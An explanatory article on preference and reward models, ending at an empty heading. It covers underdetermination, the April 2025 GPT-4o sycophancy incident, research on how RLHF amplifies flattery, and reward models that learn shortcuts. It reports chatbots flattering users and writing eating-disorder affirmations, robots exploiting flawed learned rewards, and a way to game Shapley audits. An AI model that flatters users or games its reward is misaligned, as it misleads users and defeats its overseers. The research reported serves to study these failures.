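# Opaque preference models: why people struggle to inspect, contest and correct them, and the interpretability methods meant to help

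## What a preference model is, and why a choice does not reveal its reasons

A preference model is a statistical model that predicts which of two options a person or group will prefer, based on choices people have already made. Suppose a letting website shows a tenant two flats, and the tenant picks the one that is brighter, quieter, two floors higher and £40 a month more expensive. The website fits a model to this and similar choices, then uses the model to decide which flats to show next. Each way the flats can differ, such as rent, daylight or noise, is called an attribute, and fitting the model means estimating how much weight to give each attribute.

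The website stores only which flat the tenant chose. The tenant may have wanted the light and put up with the rent, wanted quiet and treated the light as a bonus, or grown tired of viewings and taken the first flat on the page. Tenants with these different reasons would want different things from the next search, but the record of one choice would be the same for all of them.

Chatbot developers train their systems to produce responses that a preference model rates highly. Social networks, shops and streaming services rank posts, products and films by predicting what each user will choose. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2023) discusses such rankings alongside algorithms that imitate expert decisions, for instance in college admissions and in screening job applicants. Researchers have also fitted preference models to people's judgements about which patient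 should receive a donated kidney.

An operator is anyone responsible for a preference model or subject to its inferences, whether a developer, an overseer or a user. Options differ in many ways at once, so choices rarely show operators which differences mattered. The fitted model is also opaque, which leaves operators "unable to inspect, contest, or correct" its inferences when they are wrong (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026, *From Weights to Words*).

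### The Bradley–Terry model

The standard formula comes from Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. It gives the probability that a person prefers option a to option b as

P(a over b) = σ(θ·δ), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Here δ is the list of differences between a and b, one for each attribute, and θ is a list of weights of the same length. The product θ·δ multiplies each difference by its weight and adds up the results, which gives the gap between the two options' scores. The function σ turns that gap into a probability. A gap of 0 becomes 0.50, 1 becomes 0.73, 2 becomes 0.88, and −1 becomes 0.27. If a tenant's weights are 1 for daylight and 0.5 for quiet, a flat that is one unit brighter and two units noisier than its rival has a score advantage of 1 − 1 = 0, so the model predicts that the tenant is equally likely to choose either flat.

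Fitting the model means choosing the θ that makes the recorded choices most probable. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, explains that this amounts to logistic regression on score differences. Because the formula uses only these differences, adding 100 to every option's score would not change any prediction, and a single score means nothing on its own. The book recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on pairs kept out of training, by whether its probabilities match observed frequencies, and by the behaviour it leads to.

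Nobody can list the attributes of a text the way they can for a flat, so the model works on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network uses to represent texts. The difference δ then has thousands of entries, and a single entry rarely matches anything a person would name.

### How a reward model trains a chatbot

A reward model is a preference model that gives an AI system's response a numerical score. Developers usually start from a language model and replace its last layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number. Later reward models followed the pattern of OpenAI's InstructGPT, whose methods ChatGPT also adopted. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how contractors ranked four to nine responses to each of 33,000 prompts, so each ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairs. Training widened the score gap between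 the preferred and rejected response in each pair by minimising −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), where r is the score. This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, with a neural network in place of the weighted sum.

The AI system under training is called the policy. Developers give it fresh prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT, with no human labels), score each response with the reward model, and adjust the policy to make high-scoring responses more probable. They also subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. A large penalty keeps the policy close to that model, and a small one lets it change more to raise its score (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). No person judges the responses during this process, so training pushes the policy towards whatever scores highly, whether for good or bad reasons. The procedure is now one of several stages in training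 a chatbot, and Lambert says it mainly affects style and preferences that are hard to quantify. Some newer methods skip the separate reward model and adjust the policy directly on the comparisons, so the preferences still come from those comparisons.

### Why different preferences fit the same choices

Suppose the flats in the earlier example differ only in daylight and quiet. In every pair the tenant saw, the brighter flat was also quieter by the same amount, as happens when higher floors are both brighter and quieter. The flats differed by one unit of each attribute in some pairs, written (1,1), and by two units of each in the rest, written (2,2). The tenant chose the brighter, quieter flat in 73% of the (1,1) pairs and 88% of the (2,2) pairs. Three tenants with quite different preferences would produce this same record.

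| Weights on (daylight, quiet) | Pair (1,1) | Pair (2,2) | New pair (1,−1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0): only daylight counts | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| (0, 1): only quiet counts | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| (0.5, 0.5): both count equally | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.50 |

The new pair sets a brighter flat against a quieter one, and the three sets of weights now give different predictions about which flat the tenant will take. This problem is called underdetermination, which means that several sets of preferences fit the observed choices equally well. Other weights fit too, such as (3, −2), which describes a tenant who dislikes quiet. These weights also produce score gaps of 1 and 2 on the old pairs, and they give the brighter flat a probability of 0.99 in the new one. A few dozen choices between bright, noisy flats and dim, quiet ones would rule out most of the candidate weights, whereas a thousand more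 choices between flats that differ by (1,1) would rule out none.

In general, if a vector v is orthogonal to every observed difference δ, then v·δ = 0 and (θ + v)·δ = θ·δ, so the altered weights θ + v predict every recorded choice exactly as θ does. In the example, v is any multiple of (1,−1). Because n differences span at most n dimensions, a space of d dimensions has at least d − n independent directions orthogonal to all of them. Wojtowicz and colleagues use embeddings of 4,096 numbers and collect 20 choices from each person. A model fitted to one person's choices in the full embedding would leave at least 4,076 independent directions in which the weights could change without affecting the fit, though their own fits use only 10 dimensions.

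A commercial reward model learns from far more than 20 comparisons, so this count does not carry over directly. The problem remains, though, because it depends on the variety of the comparisons rather than their number. *From Approximation to Emergence* observes that if every rejected response in a dataset is obviously bad, the data may teach a preference about format or refusals and nothing about subtle truthfulness. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) studied several common kinds of data and found that more than one reward function often fits equally well, even with unlimited data. Some differences between these functions are harmless, since adding a constant to every score changes no ranking. In the flats example, however, the difference changes which flat the website recommends.

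Software still has to return one answer. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) introduces the usual remedy with medical studies that measure far more genes than they have patients. Least squares has no unique solution there, so ridge regression adds a penalty on large weights to obtain one. Preference models often use the same penalty, which favours the smallest weights among those that fit about equally well. For the flats, that means an even split, because the squares of (0.5, 0.5) add up to 0.5 while those of (1, 0) and (0, 1) add up to 1. An operator who read the weights would conclude that the tenant cares equally about light and quiet, although the tenant has given no evidence of that.

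The penalty's effect on the weights depends on the units of measurement, which have nothing to do with the tenant. If the website measures quiet on a scale with numbers ten times as large, flats that used to differ by (1,1) now differ by (1,10). A light penalty then leads to weights in the same proportion, 1 to 10, and quiet supplies 100 of every 101 parts of the score gap. The prediction for the brighter, noisier flat falls from 0.50 to 0.27, although the tenant's tastes haven't changed. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) calls this sensitivity an obvious problem with ridge regression and gives the usual fix, which is to standardise all the attributes first. Standardising removes the dependence on units, but it also ties the weights to how much each attribute varied in the dataset, which isn't a fact about the tenant either.

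*Statistical significance in high-dimensional linear models* (2012) shows that, in linear regression, the ridge estimate always lies in the space spanned by the observed data and is a reasonable estimate of the part of the true weights in that space. So a model fitted with the ridge penalty can predict well for new pairs that resemble the old ones. Outside the space spanned by the data, the method sets the estimate to zero, whatever the true weights are.

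People fill the same gap with what they know about one another. Wojtowicz and colleagues give the example of a student who picks Brown University over Penn State. Most people would guess that the student wants small classes and the liberal arts, rather than a name that comes early in the alphabet. Without that background knowledge, a Bradley–Terry model that includes alphabetical order among its attributes treats it as no less likely a reason than small classes.

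### Habit, bias and error

Unlike the tenant in the example so far, people often choose things they don't want. Kleinberg and colleagues call a task an "inversion problem" when its goal concerns a mental state, such as a preference or an expert's considered opinion, but the data record only behaviour, so the mental state has to be inferred. Their opening example is an invented smart pantry that restocks itself according to what its owner eats. The owner cannot resist Doritos and has decided to keep only a few small bags in the house. The bags empty fast, so the pantry orders bigger ones, and then more of them. It predicts what the owner eats very well, and more data would improve those predictions, but its task should be to stock what the owner wants.

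Radiologists' errors may be as much as 25% more common at the end of a shift than at the start, yet Kleinberg and colleagues knew of no system for automating medical judgements that accounted for fatigue. They also describe an audit of Facebook in the United States, which found that the Feed algorithm ranked posts by friends of another race lower, even after controlling for users' interest in the content. When asked directly, users seemed to value both groups' posts equally. This difference is weak evidence on its own, because people may answer survey questions about race in ways that make them look good. Two other findings are stronger evidence. Facebook's friend suggestions, where users decide more deliberately, did not show the same pattern, and time pressure seemed to increase the bias in a laboratory version of the task.

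Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no algorithm can recover what people want from their behaviour alone. They model a person as a reward function, which is what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions with whatever skill and bias the person has. An observer sees only the actions, and for any reward function, some planner produces exactly those actions. A tenant who chooses a bright, quiet flat may like light and quiet and choose sensibly, may hate both and consistently choose the flat they will like less, or may want nothing in particular and just behave this way.

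Scientists normally break such ties by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest program that would produce the explanation, and found that the absurd explanations are among the shortest. The fully reversed one, with opposite wants and opposite planning, is about as short as the sensible one. Ruling them out requires assumptions about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these assumptions normative, because no amount of observation can supply them.

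The result depends on the programming language used to measure program length. It also relies on a conjecture that the sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones, which Armstrong and Mindermann support by pointing to the complexity of human bias. Preference models can still be fitted, because the Bradley–Terry formula already contains the normative assumption that people choose the better option more often than not and make the most mistakes when the options are close. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this assumption comes from the modeller.

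That assumption can fail in ways that matter for chatbots. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, replaces it with a model of a judge who has little time. The log odds of choosing one response become η + β × Δ, where Δ is the difference in quality that a careful judge would find, β is the attention the judge brings to that pair, and η is a default habit, such as favouring the first response or the tidier one. An even split of votes can then mean that two responses are equally good ("hard because close") or that one contains a serious flaw that few people notice ("hard because hidden"). Under Bradley–Terry, both cases count as ties. Xing proves that comparisons alone cannot separate quality, attention and habit, which extends Armstrong and Mindermann's result to the data that reward models learn from. The contractors who labelled data for InstructGPT agreed with one another about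 73% of the time, but we cannot tell from that figure how much of their disagreement came from close calls and how much from hidden flaws.

Uneven attention can reverse a ranking. In one of Xing's examples, A is better than B, B is better than C, and a majority gets every pair right, but C's faults are glaring next to B and easy to miss next to A. If A beats both B and C in 60% of votes, and B beats C in 88%, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks B above A because B's lopsided win over C counts for so much. Xing also examined votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare the answers of two chatbots, and found circular inconsistencies larger than sampling noise, which no single scale of scores can reproduce. Pooling voters with different tastes can also create such patterns, so the finding is consistent with the theory but does not confirm it.

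Knowledge from outside people's choices can partly correct what we infer from them. Kleinberg and colleagues give search engines as a successful example. People tend to click on results near the top of the page even when better ones are lower down. Eye-tracking studies measured this habit, which let engineers discount clicks that owed more to position than to relevance. The correction improved the rankings, though it fell far short of a full account of what searchers want.

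### Three questions that are easy to confuse

"The reasons behind a preference" can mean why the person chose, what can be learned from the data, or what the trained model uses, and these can differ. Suppose the tenant chose the flat for its light. The data show only that brighter, quieter flats are preferred, and the trained model relies on quiet because of a choice of units.

In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) describe precisely how a preference model differs from its training data. The data encode the probability that one option beats the other in each pair. Bradley–Terry training approximates those probabilities as closely as it can with a single scale of scores, giving more weight to pairs that appear often. If no single scale can reproduce the probabilities exactly, the model will differ from the data however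 many comparisons there are.

Each question also needs its own evidence. To find out what a model uses, a researcher can alter an option and see how the score changes, or look inside the network. To find out what a model could learn from the data, the researcher can study the dataset before training any model. To find out the person's reasons, the researcher needs evidence from outside both the model and the dataset. Asking the person is the obvious way to get it, but an imperfect one. *Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study of personal AI assistants, cites research in which people often struggle to state their needs or motives even when asked. One of its examples is a student who has a chatbot do the homework but wants to master the subject, and an assistant that learns only from this behaviour will keep doing the homework.

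An accurate account of a model's weights can still be wrong about why a person chose a response. Knowing why people prefer a response also doesn't prove that the model relies on those reasons, since reward models can predict well from features that are nobody's reason for choosing.

### Inspecting, contesting and correcting

Inspecting a model means seeing what it relies on, contesting it means challenging that reliance with reasons, and correcting it means changing the model so that the error stops. On the letting website, inspection would show the tenant that the model gives nearly all the weight to quiet. The tenant could contest this by explaining that those flats were quiet by coincidence and that what mattered was the light. The model is corrected only when the ranking changes and the next bright flat on a busy road moves up the list. Replacing "likes quiet" with "likes light" on a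 profile page does not correct the model if the same flats keep appearing.

A tenant cannot interpret a list of 4,096 unnamed weights. Translating the weights into plain statements helps, and Wojtowicz and colleagues have tested what happens when people edit such statements. But an accurate translation includes everything in the weights, even the parts that came from a penalty or a unit of measurement, and these appear as traits of the tenant. Even a completely successful inspection can therefore turn up an accident of the fitting procedure, which only the tenant is in a position to recognise as one.

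Without such a translation, the tenant can only complain about results, by rejecting a flat or pressing a thumbs-down button. The website will add the rejection to its record and refit the model. But because flats differ in many ways, the reason for the rejection will be as hard to recover as the reason for choosing the first flat.

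## A chatbot update that rewarded flattery: GPT-4o in April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days because it was too sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users or agreed with them at the expense of accuracy or their interests. The update included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Most of what outsiders know about the causes comes from two OpenAI posts, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (29 April 2025) and the longer *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025).

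### The update and its withdrawal

OpenAI builds each update from many small changes to training, which its staff first test separately. During reinforcement learning, several reward signals score the model's responses on whether they are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. The relative weights of these signals shape how the finished model behaves.

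The April update changed how training used feedback, memory and recent data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check", and that the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data probably added to the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable responses. Testing each change separately can miss a combined effect like this. As an invented example, suppose the old rewards score a candid reply 1.0 above a flattering one, and three changes each reduce that lead by 0.4. After any one change the candid reply is still ahead by 0.6, but after all three it is behind by 0.2, and training starts to favour flattery.

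Before the launch, OpenAI tested the new version on fixed sets of prompts covering areas such as maths, coding and personality, and the results were generally good. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and tracking their ratings, side-by-side choices and usage. These users seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and launched the update, a decision it later called wrong.

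OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI, the faulty version not only flattered users but also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news item that cites Bloomberg, reports that when a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, ChatGPT wrote them.

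Nobody outside OpenAI can check its explanation of the cause. The company never published the reward models or their weights, and neither post reports an experiment that removed one change and kept the others. OpenAI called the explanation an "early assessment". The posts also differ slightly. The first describes thumbs feedback as a regular part of how OpenAI shapes its models and attributes the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback. The second describes a thumbs-based reward that this update introduced and attributes the problem to several changes. The incident therefore shows that a markedly sycophantic model passed OpenAI's review, but not how much the thumbs data contributed.

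### No measurement of the thing that changed

OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o, and some were researching related problems such as emotional reliance. But none of the tests required before launch measured sycophancy, so nobody could tell from the results whether the update gave more weight to agreement, as OpenAI believes it did.

The A/B test was poorly suited to filling this gap because it measured approval, which the update had partly trained the model on. A version could have earned more thumbs-up ratings and done well in the test either by being more useful or by flattering people.

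The expert testers could contest the launch, but they had only an impression to weigh against good metrics. If someone had measured how often the old and new versions endorsed a user's false claim, the testers could have pointed to a specific fault and argued about whether it mattered. ChatGPT's users were even less able to contest the update, because a thumbs-down click doesn't record a reason.

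The correction was just as imprecise. The new system prompt quickly reduced much of the harm but did not change the trained model. OpenAI then withdrew the whole update, including any improvements from the memory and data changes. When a reward consists of separately scored criteria, a developer can lower the weight of one of them, but must first find out which one caused the problem.

### How approval comes to reward agreement

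Eighteen months before the incident, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, examined whether people favoured agreement in Anthropic's public preference data. They took 15,000 pairs of responses in which crowdworkers had chosen the more helpful one, and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 named attributes, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. They then estimated a weight for each attribute, using the same logistic formula as the Bradley–Terry model. These weights predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a preference model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data. Agreement with the user was consistently among the most predictive attributes, though not always the first, and truthfulness also made a response more likely to be chosen. No single attribute changed that probability by more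 than about six percentage points. Even with named attributes, the analysis could not reliably separate agreement with beliefs the user had stated from agreement with beliefs the user had implied, so Sharma and colleagues reported the two together.

They also tested the preference model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. For each of 266 common misconceptions, they compared a persuasive reply that agreed with the user with replies that corrected the mistake. The agreeing reply scored higher than a correction without an explanation for 95% of the misconceptions. That figure overstates the model's preference for agreement, because those corrections could have lost for lack of an explanation. Corrections that explained the mistake usually won, but they still lost 45% of the time for the hardest misconceptions. The test was deliberately severe, since another preference model had picked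 each agreeing reply as the best of 4,096 attempts.

People who are asking about their own lives may find agreement even more attractive. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot that either endorsed their actions or disapproved of them. Those who received endorsement were about 25% more convinced that they were right and about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Across this and two related experiments, with 2,405 participants in total, people rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15% higher in quality and were 13% more likely to say they would use the chatbot again. None of the experiments included a neutral reply, so part of the difference may reflect a dislike of being criticised. But OpenAI also looked at ratings and repeat use in its A/B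 test, and in these experiments the chatbot that left people with worse judgement did better on both.

Training can amplify a slight preference among raters. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows when this happens. In its idealised version of reinforcement learning, training multiplies the probability of each reply by e^(βr) and rescales the results to add up to 1, where r is the reply's reward and β is the strength of training. When training is weak, agreement with a false belief becomes more common if agreeing replies have a higher average reward than corrections. When training is stronger, it becomes more common if agreeing replies have a higher average value of e^(βr), which depends much more on the highest-scoring replies.

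The two conditions can give opposite results. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the model can give one correction or ten different agreeing replies. Raters prefer each of nine agreeing replies to the correction 60% of the time, but the tenth is so fawning that they reject it in favor of the correction 99% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the nine each score 0.41 above the correction and the tenth scores 4.60 below it, so the agreeing replies average about 0.09 below the correction. Very weak training therefore makes agreement slightly rarer. At β = 1, however, each of the nine becomes 1.5 times as likely relative to the correction, while the tenth is almost never used. A model that agreed half the time before training, using the ten replies equally often, would now agree 57% of the time.

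Shapira and colleagues also measured how public reward models score agreement with a user's mistake. They took factual questions, added a user's wrong suggestion or an objection to a previous answer, and generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. For roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, the agreeing replies had the higher average reward. They then had a model write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more replies made agreement more common on the prompts where agreeing replies had the higher average reward and less common on the others, as the theory predicts.

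They suggest that the bias may be worst when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the replies, since someone with a mistaken belief tends to reward a reply that shares it. A thumbs-up button collects this kind of judgement. They did not test this idea, and a preference for agreement also appears in Anthropic's data, where paid crowdworkers did the judging.

### How much of the problem lies in the preferences

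Agreement is often the right response, so a preference for it isn't always a preference for sycophancy. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore labelled whether each user's claim was valid before scoring how strongly the responses agreed with it. They examined three preference datasets: the Anthropic data that Sharma and colleagues had used, votes from Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, which collects judgements from people in five countries. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often people preferred the more agreeable response to the less agreeable one than the reverse.

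| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In all three datasets, the two responses most often agreed with the user equally. Raters in the Anthropic data rewarded agreement mainly where users were right, while Chatbot Arena voters rewarded it most strongly where users were wrong about a moral or personal matter. The datasets differ in their raters, topics and instructions, so the table cannot show which of these differences caused the contrast.

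Even choices that are individually sensible can teach a model the wrong rule. If most users in a dataset are right, "agree when the user is right" and "agree with the user" fit the choices almost equally well, just as daylight and quiet both fit the tenant's choices of flats. Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that a model may learn the broader rule, and recommend checking and rebalancing the data so that it doesn't reward agreement where users need correction.

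Preference training may not be the main source of sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models on three sycophancy benchmarks after each stage of training. Before preference training, the models went through supervised fine-tuning, in which they learned to imitate example responses. By the end of that stage, they already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. Human preferences could still be partly responsible, because larger models that had been through preference training wrote many of the example responses.

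Researchers also disagree about whether models give up correct answers under pressure before they have any training beyond predicting text. Yang and colleagues found that such models did so in 59 to 78% of cases. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, found this behaviour largely absent from such models and present in every version with further training. Models at this early stage are hard to test in conversation, and Yang and colleagues had to filter out many malformed replies.

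GPT-4o had already been through these stages when OpenAI updated it, so evidence about where sycophancy begins doesn't contradict the company's explanation for the increase that April. But given that evidence, the incident is weak support for the claim that users' approval is to blame for chatbot flattery in general.

### After the rollback

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch, even when they rest on testers' impressions and the A/B results look good. It also planned to offer an optional early trial of some updates, publish fuller release notes, and give long-term satisfaction much more weight when using feedback. These commitments directly address the lack of a sycophancy test and how little the testers' unease counted, but they would not let anyone outside the company see which behaviour its reward signals reinforce.

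Later measurements show that the problem extends well beyond one faulty update. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from several developers, including GPT-4o and GPT-5. When people asked for personal advice, the models offered emotional validation in 72% of replies, while humans did so in 22%. When the two sides of a moral conflict were presented in separate conversations, the models told both sides they were not in the wrong 48% of the time. These averages combine models from different companies and periods, so they cannot show whether OpenAI's changes worked.

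OpenAI had also said that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a general effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues have since found such an effect in a test of 14 models. Placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points. Earlier conversation that revealed a persona also raised the rate, even when the persona was someone else's. A long stretch of impersonal analytical text lowered it slightly.

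## Reward models that predict well from the wrong features

Developers usually test a reward model on comparisons held out from training, measuring how often it gives people's preferred response the higher score. High held-out accuracy shows that what the model learned carries over to new comparisons, but it doesn't show which features the model relies on. The model may rely on a shortcut, a feature that predicts preferences in the training data without being a reason for them. Test comparisons normally come from the same people, prompts and chatbots as the training comparisons, so a shortcut that works in training will usually work in the test too.

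In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) looked for shortcuts in reward models trained on two collections of human preferences. Earlier experiments had shown that a reward model can pass its tests and still train bad behaviour.

### High accuracy, bad behaviour

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) wrote a true reward for each of three simulated robot tasks. For each task, they used the true reward to label which of two recorded movements was better, and fitted a reward model to 52,326 such comparisons. They then trained robots on the learned reward and on the true one.

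| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success rate, true reward | Success rate, learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 83% | 10% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 99% | 60% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 97% | 1% |

In the feeding task, the robot had to bring a spoon to a person's mouth. The reward model could predict which movement was better from the spoon's signed distance to the mouth, which is positive in front of the mouth and negative behind it. Most of the recorded movements approached from the front, so a smaller distance was better in almost every comparison. The model therefore gave its highest scores to a spoon behind the person's head, and training pushed the robot in that direction.

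The learned reward scored these robots at 277 and the robots trained on the true reward at 124, so the training had worked and the learned reward was at fault. Tien and colleagues call this causal confusion, because the model treats a feature that merely accompanies good behaviour as its cause. Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint angles, greatly improved the reaching robot. Accuracy on held-out comparisons predicted behaviour poorly, and in some cases a more accurate reward model produced a worse robot.

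Those experiments used preferences generated by a formula, but Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found a related problem with human judgements of text. They trained five copies of a language model from scratch, differing only in the random seed, then trained five reward models from each copy on the same preference data. For chatbot helpfulness, the 25 largest reward models averaged 69.2% accuracy, with a standard deviation of only 0.6 points. But when two reward models built on different copies each picked the best of 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time.

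Disagreement about 16 similar responses might not matter much, but reward models built on other copies also gave the winning response a markedly lower score. As in the example of the flats, the preference data underdetermined how to score responses unlike those in the dataset, so their scores depended on the random seed.

Averaging the scores of several reward models reduced the problem but did not remove it, because the models shared some errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a summariser for factual accuracy, its summaries became too short, and none of the reward models penalised this. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that averaging cancels independent errors but does not remove a bias that all the models share. Agreement between reward models is therefore weak evidence that their scores depend on the right features.

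### Two datasets and a measure of memorisation

Tien and colleagues could recognise a bad reward function because they had written the true one, but nobody has a true reward function for human preferences. Verhoeven and colleagues instead studied which features of the data were associated with a reward model's successes and failures. They chose two datasets with detailed information about the people and responses involved.

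Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries to talk with 21 language models for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. Each participant opened a conversation, received up to four responses from different models, and rated each one on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", stored as a number from 1 to 100. The highest-rated model then supplied two responses at each later turn. The researchers told the models to keep responses to 50 words or fewer, partly so that length would not sway the ratings. They also asked participants which attributes mattered to them, before the conversations began and again after each one, and the two sets of answers were only weakly correlated.

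*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Community Alignment dataset. Different chatbots often give culturally similar answers, so Zhang and colleagues sampled four responses from a single model in a way that made their viewpoints more varied. Participants chose their favourite of the four. Verhoeven and colleagues used its English conversations, which came from people in India and the United States. They obtained about 137,000 response pairs from this dataset and 58,000 from PRISM.

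Verhoeven and colleagues measured counterfactual memorisation by comparing reward models that saw a pair in training with reward models that did not. The measure is the average probability that the first group gives to the person's actual choice, minus the second group's average. If those averages are 0.9 and 0.3, the difference is 0.6, and the models could predict the choice only by memorising it. If they are 0.90 and 0.88, the models can predict the choice from a general rule without having seen the pair. Two averages of 0.2 give a difference of zero even though both groups predict the choice poorly, so the researchers analysed both averages as well as the difference.

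For each dataset, Verhoeven and colleagues trained 25 reward models on different subsets of the data, with each pair appearing in 20 of the 25 subsets. They kept each person's choices together, so a model could not learn someone's tastes from some choices and apply them to the rest. They then used software to label every response for 84 features, including length, politeness, emotion, refusals and sycophancy, and added the datasets' own records, such as which chatbot wrote a response and how strongly the person preferred it.

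A small neural network given this information explained 56% of the variation (R²) in the reward models' performance on PRISM and 63% on Community Alignment for pairs in the training data. For held-out pairs, it explained 52% and 38%. Verhoeven and colleagues also searched for features automatically with a sparse autoencoder, but had difficulty reproducing the features an earlier study reported.

### Dividing the credit between attributes

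To find out which features mattered most, Verhoeven and colleagues used Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a way to divide a team's earnings among its members. In a model, the attributes are the team, and the amount to divide is the gap between the prediction for one case and the average prediction. The attributes join one at a time, and each receives credit for the change in the prediction when it joins. Because this change depends on who has already joined, the method averages over every possible order:

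φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

Here φᵢ is the credit for attribute i, d is the number of attributes, S runs over every set of attributes that leaves out i, and v(S) is the prediction when only the attributes in S are known. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the attributes in S come before i.

The formula does not specify how v(S) should fill in the unknown attributes. The interventional version draws their values at random from the whole dataset, ignoring the known attributes, while the conditional version uses values that tend to occur with the known ones.

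Suppose half the flats on the letting website are bright and quiet, with a value of 1 for both daylight and quiet, and the other half are dim and noisy, with a value of 0 for both. The model gives each flat a score equal to its value for quiet and ignores daylight. A bright, quiet flat scores 1 and the average flat scores 0.5, so there is a difference of 0.5 to divide between the two attributes.

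| Known attributes | Interventional prediction | Conditional prediction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Daylight only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Quiet only | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

In the interventional version, daylight never changes the prediction, so quiet is assigned the whole 0.5. In the conditional version, knowing that a flat is bright means knowing that it is also quiet, so whichever attribute is added first is assigned all the credit. Averaging over the two orders gives each 0.25.

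Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, used an example like this to argue for the interventional version, because an attribute that the model ignores should receive no credit. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argued that the choice between versions depends on the question, and tested this on two problems. Using a model of loan defaults, they changed applicants' details in the order that each version ranked them. Following the interventional ranking lowered the predicted risk much faster, so it would be more useful to a rejected applicant who wants to know what to change. They also simulated patients' responses to a drug from the activity of 40 genes out of 1,000. The conditional ranking found more of the 40, because the fitted model had dropped some genes that varied together with others.

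In the flats example, the interventional answer correctly identifies what the website's model uses. The conditional answer correctly shows that the records fit a preference for daylight as well as they fit a preference for quiet. Neither gives the tenant's reason for choosing the flat. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), the two methods give the same answer only when the attributes are independent, which is unusual in real data.

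Each version also has a technical weakness, described in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020). The interventional version runs the model on cases it never saw in training, such as a bright, noisy flat. A dishonest developer can exploit this by building a model that discriminates on real cases and behaves fairly on the artificial ones. The conditional version requires a second model of how the attributes vary together, and its results depend on which attributes the analyst lists. If the website also recorded floor height, and floor height always matched the other two attributes, those two would each receive a third of the credit instead of half.

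### Shapley values for a choice between two options

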